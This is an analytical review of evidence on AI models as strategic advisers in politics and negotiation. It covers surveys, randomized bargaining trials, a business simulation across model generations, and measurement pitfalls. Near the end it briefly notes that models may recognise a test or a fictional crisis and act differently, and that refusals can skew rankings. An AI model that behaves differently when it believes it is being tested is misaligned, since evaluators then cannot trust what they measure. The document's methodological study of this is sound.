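The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026 and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026). Of those surveyed, 57% used AI at work every day, up from 34% a year earlier, and 35% called it very effective in improving their work, up from 24%. When asked about the most valuable ways it had helped, 38% named drafting proposals and internal documents, 37% summarising large amounts of text, and 34% brainstorming for message or strategy. Two thirds had run into problems with accuracy or reliability.

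These answers are weak evidence of strategic competence. A consultant can be right that a chatbot saves her two hours a day on proposals without knowing whether its advice on themes is good, because she never sees the same campaign run without it. Consultants on both sides of a race can also call a chatbot very effective, even though one side loses. Satisfaction is also related to attitudes toward AI. Among Republican members, 56% thought AI's role in recent campaigns had been mostly positive, compared with 21% of Democrats, and daily users were more than twice as positive as the rest. Daily use may have taught people what the tools can do, or enthusiasts may have been the ones who kept using them. The 11% who said AI was a core part of the services they sell also have a commercial reason to speak well of it.

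In Campaigns & Elections' *Can AI Actually Make Strategic Decisions for Your Campaign Right Now?*, the strategist Caitlin Huxley describes asking a chatbot in 2025 for ten ways to reach voters in apartment complexes. She dismissed most of them. The chatbot suggested asking property managers for access, but in her experience getting in was never the problem; residents do not open their doors. It also suggested offering transport to the polls, though large complexes often house the polling place. After she explained these objections, it combined the ideas she had liked, and she thought one of the results, texting residents personalised video invitations to a nearby event, might work. She suspected she could have thought of texting them in less time than she spent prompting.

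Huxley wondered which of the ten ideas a first-time candidate would have tried. This matters because the people most likely to rely on a chatbot are those least able to spot its bad suggestions. But she tested only one model on one problem, and she judged the answers herself, knowing where they came from. Nobody asked a human consultant for ten ideas, so we can't tell whether she would have rejected as many of those.

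Delany argues in *AI is Not an 'I Win' Button* that AI tools help a small team do the work of a larger one only if its members know politics. He recalls a candidate who wanted to run as "the blockchain candidate" without knowing what that meant. A chatbot could have written all her speeches without improving her theme.

When models summarise news, a task over a third of the consultants valued, they may mistake party material for independent journalism. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports that researchers studying Japan's 2026 election asked models to sort 30 web addresses into news media and public relations. The models labelled the major newspapers and broadcasters correctly every time, but frequently classed the Japanese Communist Party's site as independent journalism. The party publishes a daily newspaper, free to read online, that looks much like any other. A campaign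 that relied on summaries containing this error could mistake a rival's talking points for public opinion.

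## Randomized trials of AI help for human negotiators and strategists

Huxley had to judge for herself which of her chatbot's ideas were good. Advice changes results only through the person who receives it, so testing the model alone cannot show how much it helps. Randomized trials can measure this by giving the model to only some people and comparing their results with everyone else's.

### Why a strong model may not make its user stronger

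Advice helps only if the user asks for it, understands it, trusts it and acts on it. Suppose a party leader in coalition talks has an excellent model on her laptop. She consults it on half of her important decisions, because the rest come up in meetings where she can't type. She understands its advice 90% of the time, trusts what she understands 70% of the time, and carries out 80% of what she trusts, since her colleagues sometimes refuse. The model then influences 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 25%, of her decisions. If she trusted it more, it would influence more of her decisions, but she would also act on more of its mistakes.

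Since people can ignore a tool, uplift, the effect of giving them access to a model, differs from the effect of using it. Suppose researchers offer a model to 100 of 200 negotiators, chosen at random, and 60 of the 100 use it. Those with the offer average 53 points in a scored negotiation and the others average 50, so the effect of the offer is 3 points. If the model did nothing for the 40 who ignored it, the 60 users must account for the whole gain:

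Effect of use = effect of the offer / share who used it = 3 / 0.6 = 5 points

Comparing users with non-users would overstate the effect, because the better negotiators chose to use the model. If users averaged 57 and non-users 47, the gap would be 10 points, but the users would have averaged 52 without the model, so its real effect on them would be 5 points. A party deciding whether to buy the tool for its staff needs to know the 3-point average effect of offering it, while a negotiator who is sure to use it cares more about the 5-point effect of using it.

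The division works only if helping some people has no effect on those who ignore the help. This is often untrue in a negotiation, where users and non-users make deals with each other.

### Adviser, coach and delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of AI help on 243 people in 81 groups of three. Each player started with chips of different colours and private values for each colour. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, chance decided which of them made the trade. After nine turns, the researchers divided the group's total gain by the largest gain possible.

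Each group played three games with a different kind of AI help in each, and the order of the three kinds was random. The adviser proposed a move, which the player could accept or change. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with prompts built for the game. Players chose on every turn whether to use the help.

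In simulations, groups of these AI players achieved 59.5% of the possible gain, slightly more than the 53.7% achieved by groups of unaided people in an earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In that study, programs based on Bayesian statistics reached 74% to 80%.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for future games | 44% | 15% | 19% |
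| Players who used it for at least one offer | 72% | 62% | 65% |
| Change in the group's share of the possible gain | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
| p-value, corrected for three comparisons | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offer made with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offer made without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI help. Many of those who preferred the adviser liked keeping control, but only access to the delegate showed any sign of raising gains. The p-value for that effect was 0.033 before the researchers corrected for three comparisons and 0.10 afterwards, so the abstract's claim that groups "only significantly increase collective surplus under Delegate access" is too strong.

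The paper also cites positive results for individuals as support, but these are the group result on a different scale. Each player's score is part of the group's total, so the average individual gain of 2.8 points is the group's gain of 8.4 divided by three. Dividing 2.8 by the 64.6% who used the delegate gives the paper's estimate of 4.3 points for the effect of using it.

There are other reasons to doubt the 8.4-point estimate. The unaided groups came from the earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned to get help or go without. The estimate is also larger than the 5.8-point lead that all-AI groups had over all-human ones, although the delegate made only about half of the offers. Mixed groups may do better than both all-AI and all-human groups, but luck or a difference between the two studies seems more likely. The adviser may have helped by more than the estimated 0.6 points,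 since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 8.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's apparent advantage to a "human filter". Players with an adviser wrote 45% of their offers without it and changed 29% of the drafts they requested, and these changes made the trades smaller more often than larger. Players with a coach revised their offers 30.5% of the time after receiving its comments.

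This explanation does not fit all of the results. Players accepted almost as many AI-assisted offers in the adviser games (158) as in the delegate games (160), and those trades created about the same value. The delegate games did better because people made better offers on their own, which edits to the AI's drafts cannot explain. The researchers suggest that the delegate's bold offers raised the standard for everyone, but the adviser games had about as many good AI offers without the same improvement.

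Time pressure also put the adviser and the coach at a disadvantage. The model took about 11 seconds to answer, and players had 60 seconds for each turn. A minister who gets a memo the night before has more time to weigh the advice.

In the delegate games, players who made all their own offers averaged 21.8% of the group's possible gain, compared with 20.1% for those who used the delegate and 17.9% for players in the unaided groups. The first group's lead over the unaided players may be due to chance (corrected p = 0.16). Skilled bargainers may also have preferred to play for themselves.

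The estimate of 4.3 points for the effect of use assumes that non-users gained nothing, so it is too high if they gained from their opponents' delegates. Non-users finished 3.9 points above the unaided average, while users finished only 2.2 points above it. But if the weaker bargainers chose the delegate, it may have helped them by more than 2.2 points.

### When the other side knows about the AI

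The players in that trial could not tell who was using AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested what happens when players think an opponent is an AI. They had 2,234 people in the United States divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although every player was a person. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round.

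The researchers attribute 71% of the gap to worse terms in the deals these players joined, and the rest to being left out of deals more often. The gap was similar whether people were told that the AI was acting for a human (£0.148 per round) or independently (£0.160). It showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds.

A small party that sent an AI delegate to coalition talks could therefore lose some of what it gained from the model's skill because of how the other parties reacted. The experiment does not show how people would treat a human negotiator who had consulted a chatbot beforehand, which is more likely in politics.

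### The experiment with 120 executives

*When AI Joins the Table* reports far larger gains. Between May and November 2024, 120 senior executives on negotiation courses acted out the sale of a law library between two firms. When only one side had a language model, assisted buyers reportedly got deals 48.2% better than their counterparts, and assisted sellers got deals 40.6% better. When both sides had one, joint gains were reportedly 84.4% higher than when neither did.

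These figures come from a description on Mendeley Data, a repository for research files, and no journal appears to have published the study. The participants had 2.5 hours of training in using language models for negotiation, an hour to prepare and 35 minutes to negotiate. Those with a model could consult it during the talks only in one three-minute break, so most of the help came in preparation, which is also when a political negotiator could most easily use it.

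The description does not mention random assignment or give confidence intervals. Each of the four conditions ran 15 times, for a total of 60 negotiations, so 120 executives would be exactly enough for one person per side if each negotiated once. But the description uses the word "teams". If each side had more than one person, some executives must have negotiated more than once, and the results would not be independent.

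The percentages are also hard to interpret. If "counterparts" means the opposing negotiators, and the two sides were dividing a fixed total, a result 48.2% better is a split of about 60–40. GPT-5 got about the same share when it bargained alone against business students.

The joint gain of 84.4% would be possible only if unaided pairs had achieved at most 54% of the available value (1 / 1.844 ≈ 0.54). The business-student pairs described earlier achieved 87% in a job-offer exercise, which left room for an improvement of only about 15%. Executives without a semester of training may have done much worse on a harder exercise, but the description does not include the total value available.

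The study's author, Yadvinder Singh Rana, also has a probable commercial interest in the result. In *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, an episode of the podcast AI meets Negotiation Expertise, he presents the findings alongside systems he has developed for sales and procurement teams. The study is a good reason to run a larger trial, but its percentages are too uncertain to use as estimates of how much AI helps negotiators.

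### Coaching and a marketplace trial

At a Harvard summit in March 2025, Harang Ju of MIT presented a trial of live coaching. Pairs of people negotiated online, and some received AI suggestions meant to make their chat messages warm, dominant or just fluent. The summary in the Program on Negotiation's *PON AI Summit* describes the design and hypotheses but gives no results.

Michael Morris of Columbia University presented ACE, an AI coach that looks for mistakes in a practice negotiation. People negotiated twice, and those who received ACE's feedback improved significantly more than those who received other feedback or none. The summary does not include the size of the difference. Unlike Ju's trial, which tested whether a model can help during a negotiation, this one tested whether a model can teach people to negotiate.

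A fair trial of AI coaching also has to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the lessons it delivers. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) is well designed for this. Some participants used Trucey, an AI coach built on negotiation theory, to prepare to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off. Others used ordinary ChatGPT, and a third group read a handbook with the same theory for the same length of time. If Trucey did no better than the handbook, talking to a model would add little to the written lessons.

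Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, registered a trial with real money on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Deng plans for 100 buyers to contact 2,000 sellers, 500 under each of four conditions: no AI, AI information only, AI information plus AI messages sent unedited, and AI information plus AI messages that the buyer can edit. Comparing the last two would show directly whether people improve or worsen the AI's messages, which *Choose Your Agent* left open. The registry entry, last updated in February 2026, gives May as the expected end date and contains no results.

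Every buyer negotiates under all four conditions, which cancels out differences in skill between buyers. But a buyer who picks up a good argument from the AI in one negotiation can use it in a later one without AI, which would make the AI's effect look smaller than it is.

### Who gains from strategic advice

The best-known early trial of AI help suggested that weaker workers gain most. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of the 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants in their trial. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%. On a business problem designed to be beyond the model, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

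Running a business is closer to political strategy, because nobody sets the task in advance. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly assigned 640 Kenyan business owners to receive either a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The assistant's average effect on an index of revenue and profit was close to zero, but owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median gained about 15%, while the others lost about 8%.

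The weaker owners' loss is more certain than the stronger owners' gain, because the confidence interval for the gain just includes zero. The version in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and says that the stronger owners "may have benefited by over 15%". These are effects of being offered the assistant. The effects of using it would be only slightly larger, since 275 of the 322 owners offered it (85%) used it at least once.

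The two groups of owners asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on it differently. Among weaker owners, 39% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and those with it were 11.8 percentage points more likely to do so. Stronger owners made changes that suited their own businesses, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Otis and colleagues treat this part of the analysis as exploratory.

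The same advice can help one person and hurt another. Suppose a model gives a campaign five suggestions, of which two would each gain it 4 points and three would each lose it 3. A manager who picks one at random would lose 0.2 points on average (0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 3), while a manager who picks a good one 80% of the time would gain 2.6 (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3). The consultants had less need to choose, because the model's answer was good enough to use directly on most of their tasks. Users of political advice usually do have to choose, so experienced strategists may gain more from it than beginners.

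Knowing where to use a model also matters. In March 2026, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, who also worked on the Kenyan trial, published a field experiment with 515 start-ups. Some of the firms learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. These firms found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The revenue figure is probably the least reliable, because a few very successful start-ups can earn most of a group's revenue.

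*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Philipp Schoenegger, Tetlock and colleagues in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when its instructions made it overconfident. The 991 participants forecast with a good assistant, the overconfident one or a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both of the stronger assistants improved accuracy by about a quarter, and less skilled forecasters did not consistently gain more than others. The study did not establish why the overconfident assistant helped, but people may have benefited from the extra facts or from thinking longer about each question.

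### Whether the gains last

The trials provide little evidence on how long gains last. In the Kenyan trial, researchers surveyed the owners for two months while the assistant was still available, so the results do not show whether the stronger owners would have kept their gains without it. The three-player games all took place in one session of about an hour. Debaters who practised against a persuasive AI (described in the previous section) did not improve significantly, which suggests that people do not always learn a strong model's skills by working with it.

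A gain can also disappear when the other side gets the same help. If a model adds 1 point to one campaign's vote margin and its rival then buys the same model, both may end up no better off than before. A trial that helps only one side measures the advantage of having the model first. In coalition talks, by contrast, both parties can keep the value they create by finding better trades. The executives' experiment also suggests this, since the two sides' gains reportedly differed by only 2.2% when both had a model, but the experiment's weaknesses apply to this result too.

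### Political and crisis decision-makers

No published trial seems to have randomly given politicians, their staff or crisis officials access to a model and measured how their decisions changed. The NATO officers in the Arctic exercise played against a model, and the national-security experts in the US–China crisis game faced the same choices as one, but neither group had a model's advice. The people in the trials above were mostly paid online participants, consultants and business owners, and none of them had to answer to a parliament or to voters.

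Crisis exercises would be the easiest place to start, because governments already run them. Researchers could give a model to a random half of the teams in a simulated flood or border incident, then have specialists rate the decisions without knowing which teams had the model. By the formula used earlier for election campaigns, detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation would take 63 teams in each half, or 630 people in total with five officials to a team.

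Detecting a difference between the model's effects on weak and strong teams would take about four times as many teams as detecting an average effect of the same size. There are enough local emergency managers for a trial that large, but not enough ministers or generals. A smaller trial might find no average effect, as in Kenya, and miss that the model was making the weakest teams perform worse.

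## How measured competence has changed across model generations

Most trials of AI help used models that their developers have since replaced, so the results may not apply to current models. Comparing an old study with a new one is a poor way to find out what has changed. For example, GPT-4 never used a nuclear weapon in the eight-country simulation, while GPT-5.2 often escalated to the nuclear level in Payne's crisis game. The two games had different rules, so this difference doesn't show that OpenAI's models became more warlike.

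### What a trend needs

Measuring a trend reliably requires one unchanged test, many models, the same scaffolding for each, and a human baseline. If the test changes, a higher score may mean that the test became easier. With only a few models, a rise may be due to chance. If the newest model gets a planner and the older ones do not, the planner may explain the improvement. Without human scores, rising scores show improvement but not whether the latest model is competent.

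Few studies meet all four conditions. Shadarevian and colleagues ran 12 models through the same card games, but compared them with perfect play instead of people. Zhu and colleagues had a good student baseline, but the students bargained against only one model, GPT-5. A business simulation that Allen and McDonald gave to 34 models, 21 commercial and 13 open, comes closest to meeting the conditions.

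### Running a battery company

Each model managed a fictional battery maker for eight simulated years. At the start, an established type of battery brought in about 80% of revenue and a new technology brought in the rest. Every year the model received sales data, customer preferences and market news, and replied with 14 numbers that set prices, sales forecasts and research spending for the two technologies.

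Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery, and good management can only limit the loss. The new battery can replace the old one, but only after several years of steady research that may not pay off. A manager can run out of money by spending too much on the new battery too early, or end up with a shrinking company by ignoring it.

The sales forecast creates another risk. Research spending cannot exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so an optimistic forecast allows more research. But a manager whose sales fall at least 50% short of the forecast in any year is fired, which ends the simulation early. Repeated smaller misses or three straight years of losses have the same result.

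The simulation does not tell players whether to maximise profit, revenue or growth, so Allen and McDonald combined three measures:

Score = (P + R + E) / 3

P is total profit over the eight years, E is revenue from the new technology in the final year, and R is all other revenue. Each is rescaled so that the worst run in the data gets 0 and the best gets 1.

Teachers have used this simulation for years, so models' training data could include advice on how to win it. When the researchers asked six models to explain the simulation by name, four described it accurately and in detail. The researchers therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers, and rewrote the introduction. None of the six gave useful advice when asked about the renamed version.

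The human baseline came from 249 second-year MBA students at a leading American business school, who played between 2018 and 2025. Of these, 169 played in 2018 or 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so most could not have had a chatbot's help. However, the students played at home, unsupervised, during a course on innovation that covered the dilemma in the simulation, which gave them a hint the models lacked. Their results also varied so widely that beating the average student is a modest achievement. Their average total profit was $62 million, and its standard error implies a standard deviation of about $80 million.

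### The rise and the fall

GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 generation scored well below the students. Later models improved, and several from late 2024 and early 2025 passed the student average. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The open models mostly did much worse and showed no clear trend.

Then GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the average student and only slightly above GPT-4 Turbo. When the researchers added models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also fell short. These models tended to earn high profits but little revenue from the new battery. In one run, GPT-5 decided to "pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times" (QSC was the disguised name of the new technology). The project's results page, *BBB Benchmark*, also describes steady improvement followed by a recent regression.

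Part of the fall came from early dismissals, which cut the weaker models' total revenue. To test this, the researchers ran an easier version in which managers cannot be dismissed. GPT-5 and o3 again made good profits and neglected the new technology, so dismissal was not the whole explanation. But the top of the ranking changed, with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) coming first and o3-mini dropping noticeably.

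Allen and McDonald attribute much of o3-mini's success in the harder version to cautious pricing, which kept it from being dismissed. In many runs it earned about $50 million from the new battery in the final year after spending very little on research into it. The best score in the main test therefore reflected less foresight than it seemed to. When dismissal was impossible, one of the newest models did best. The researchers treat these two results as exceptions, but the results weaken the claim that frontier models as a group became worse at strategy.

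The newer models may also have assumed that profit was the goal. In another check, the researchers told every model to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still scored lower than the lighter models had without that instruction. The lighter models overreacted, neglected the old battery and lost their jobs much sooner. With the instruction, scores rose roughly in line with release date instead of falling, although the overall average was lower.

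### Does the score reward one style?

The score also favours growth, because two of its three parts measure revenue and models that did well on one tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.76). Profit had a correlation of only 0.20 with revenue from the new technology.

Suppose a cautious model gets 0.9 for profit, 0.4 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology, and a balanced one gets 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5:

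Cautious: (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.47

Balanced: (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.57

If profit counted for half of the score and the other two parts for a quarter each, both models would score 0.575. With any more weight on profit, the cautious model would score higher. Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the score depends on its weights and recommend reading it alongside the three results it combines.

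This does not mean the newer models played well, because a company that ignores the new battery usually ends the simulation weaker than it started. A score based only on eight years of profit would hide that. But the simulation is meant to teach the danger of neglecting new technology, so its rules reward players who expect that lesson. In another industry, the new technology might fail, and GPT-5's caution would look sensible.

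### Age or size

Release dates do not predict the models' performance very well. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, yet o4-mini came second and o3 scored below the students. Claude Sonnet 4, which also did well, came out a month later. Both o3 and o4-mini reason at length before answering, but o3 is larger and more expensive. The apparent decline over time may therefore partly reflect a difference between large and light models.

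Allen and McDonald suggest a different cause, that developers tune their newest models for coding, science and chat in ways that make them worse at handling uncertainty. Up to o4-mini, models with higher scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, also did better in the simulation. Among the latest models, those with higher GPQA scores did worse. That pattern fits their explanation but would also appear if large models did worse for some other reason. Testing the same model before and after this tuning would be a better check.

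The models that neglected the new battery may have forecast continued profits from the old business, much as the more capable models in Merrill, Lee and Karger's forecasting study forecast continued growth. A party that relies on ageing, loyal voters faces a similar choice when it decides how much to spend on winning younger ones. A model that behaves like GPT-5 might advise the party to concentrate on its loyal voters, but nobody has tested whether this behavior carries over to politics.

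### Tests that show gains

Zhu and colleagues found large gains on some measures of negotiation. GPT-4.1 correctly calculated the value of its own final deal 5.4% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 99.6% of the time. A negotiator needs this calculation to know whether an offer is better than walking away. The weaker models also sometimes accepted deals worse than their best alternative. Four models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoided such deals in less than 99% of cases. GPT-5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro always avoided them.

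The improvement in arithmetic probably has more to do with reasoning before answering than with model generation, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as a jump between generations. OpenAI's o4-mini, released two days after GPT-4.1, got the sum right 95.8% of the time. Grok 3 got it right 15.3% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the smaller Grok 3 Mini, which reasons at length.

Models with better arithmetic did not reliably get a larger share of the pie. The table lists each company's models from oldest to newest, tested without scaffolding. Bargaining skill is measured relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a model with a positive score should get, on average, more than half of the pie against it.

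| Models, oldest to newest | Correct value of own deal | Share of the maximum joint value | Bargaining skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 → GPT-5.2 | 5% → 100% → 100% | 81% → 96% → 92% | −0.07 → 0.22 → 0.01 |
| Grok 3 → Grok 4 → Grok 4.1 Fast | 15% → 94% → 80% | 85% → 94% → 84% | 0.00 → −0.01 → 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 Pro | 12% → 95% | 75% → 95% | 0.00 → −0.02 |

Gemini 3 Pro was far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at finding trades when each negotiated with a copy of itself, but against each other the two would split the value almost evenly. GPT-5.2 could expect only about 45% of the value against GPT-5, a gap too large to be chance. An adviser that finds better packages would still be useful in coalition talks, even if it were no better at claiming a larger share.

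Forecasting and persuasion have improved more steadily. On TakeOverBench, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0% on forecasting, GPT-4 Turbo 9% and GPT-5 23%, all with the same prompt and access to the crowd's forecast. Newer systems have roughly caught up with superforecasters. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, chatbots from 2025 were more persuasive than a campaign advertisement, while an earlier study of Claude 3.5 in a similar setting found no significant difference.

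### What distorts comparisons

Some models refuse political or violent tasks, as Claude 3 Haiku did when asked about Harris, and how researchers count refusals can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another refuses 20 and gets 56 of the other 80 right. The second model leads 70% to 60% if researchers drop the refusals, but trails 56% to 60% if they count them as mistakes. Refusals did not affect the first advertising experiment, in which every chatbot argued the side it was told to argue.

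Safety training can also change how a model plays without making it refuse. This may be why GPT-4 was much more restrained than GPT-4-Base in the eight-country simulation. A model that has learned not to bluff may lose some negotiations, and its score would then understate how well it understands the game.

Whether a newer model appears more persuasive than an older one can depend on the prompt. In the advertising experiments, GPT-5 moved opinion more than GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt (20.4 points versus 17.1), but slightly less when the models were told to rely on information (11.0 versus 12.7). The two models took part in separate experiments that differed in other ways, including which side the chatbots argued, so the exact differences are uncertain. Researchers could reduce the problem by putting equal effort into developing a good prompt for each model, then reporting results for both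 the plain prompt and the best one.

Scaffolding has similar effects. On TakeOverBench, asking models to reason in writing before answering raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 15% to 19% but lowered o3's from 20% to 14%. With Zhu and colleagues' tracker and planner, Grok 3 rose from fifth place to second, just ahead of the newer Grok 4, while GPT-5.2 fell from third to ninth. Answer format can also affect scores. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the required format for its final answer only 68% of the time. Its failures often came from adding an explanation to an otherwise correct deal, which a stricter scoring program could count as poor bargaining.

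A model may also recognise a test from its training data, even after researchers change the names, and newer models are trained on more recent text. Separately, a model may detect that a crisis is fictional and act more boldly, or more carefully, than it would for a real minister. Researchers could check for this by comparing the model's choices in an obviously artificial version of a crisis and a realistic version of the same crisis.

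Researchers often test small, cheap models because a long simulation can require thousands of replies. Payne used Gemini 3 Flash alongside the much larger GPT-5.2, and Li and Ji predicted reactions to climate messages with three small models. Results from small models may not hold for the same companies' best models. In the table above, Gemini 3 Pro is both newer and larger than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the comparison does not show how much of its improvement came from each difference. Larger models did not always do better in the battery simulation, so researchers cannot simply adjust small models' scores upward.

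A test can show little further progress once the best models get nearly everything right. GPT-5 already got 99.6% of its sums right, which left GPT-5.2 almost no room to improve. Zhu and colleagues argue that negotiations between models avoid this problem because the task becomes harder as the opponents improve. However, the scores are relative, so if all models improved equally, their average share of the value being negotiated would still be half. Including a few old models or fixed programs in every round would give researchers a stable reference point.

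Selective reporting can also create a false trend. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions of a model on a public leaderboard where chance moves each score by about 10 points, then publishes only the best. The published score will be about 15 points too high on average, while the score of a rival that enters one version will have no such bias. This matters when researchers compare strategy scores with leaderboard ratings, as Allen and McDonald did with LMArena.

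### The models of autumn 2026

Researchers have run very few of these tests on the strongest current models. For each type of test, the table lists the newest models in the studies discussed so far.

| Kind of test | Newest models tested |
|---|---|
| Card games with exact rules | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Prediction and advice in simulated worlds | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
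| Persuasive conversations | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Single recommendations in a crisis | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Crisis games over many turns | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Scored negotiations and the battery company | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Diplomacy with ordinary models | o3, Kimi-K2 |
| Trials of AI help in bargaining games | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect card play is therefore the only strategic result here for OpenAI's flagship, and it comes from two-player games that involve no talking. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, lists GPT-5.5, an intermediate model, first among 15 models on Age of LLM, in which two models fight each other on a small grid. The newsletter marks the scores as self-reported, and combat on a grid is very different from coalition talks.

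None of these studies covers Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Both models date from late September 2026, so outside researchers have had little time to publish work on them. Developers also run tests that they never publish, so the models may have been tested already.

The tests closest to politics are the most out of date. The negotiation results are about ten months old, and the Diplomacy results are more than a year old. Earlier models' results are an uncertain guide to the new models, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 came out only four months apart and behaved very differently in both the negotiations and the easier version of the battery company test. Some of the old tests would be easy to rerun, since Allen and McDonald have published their code and the Diplomacy games are cheap to run.
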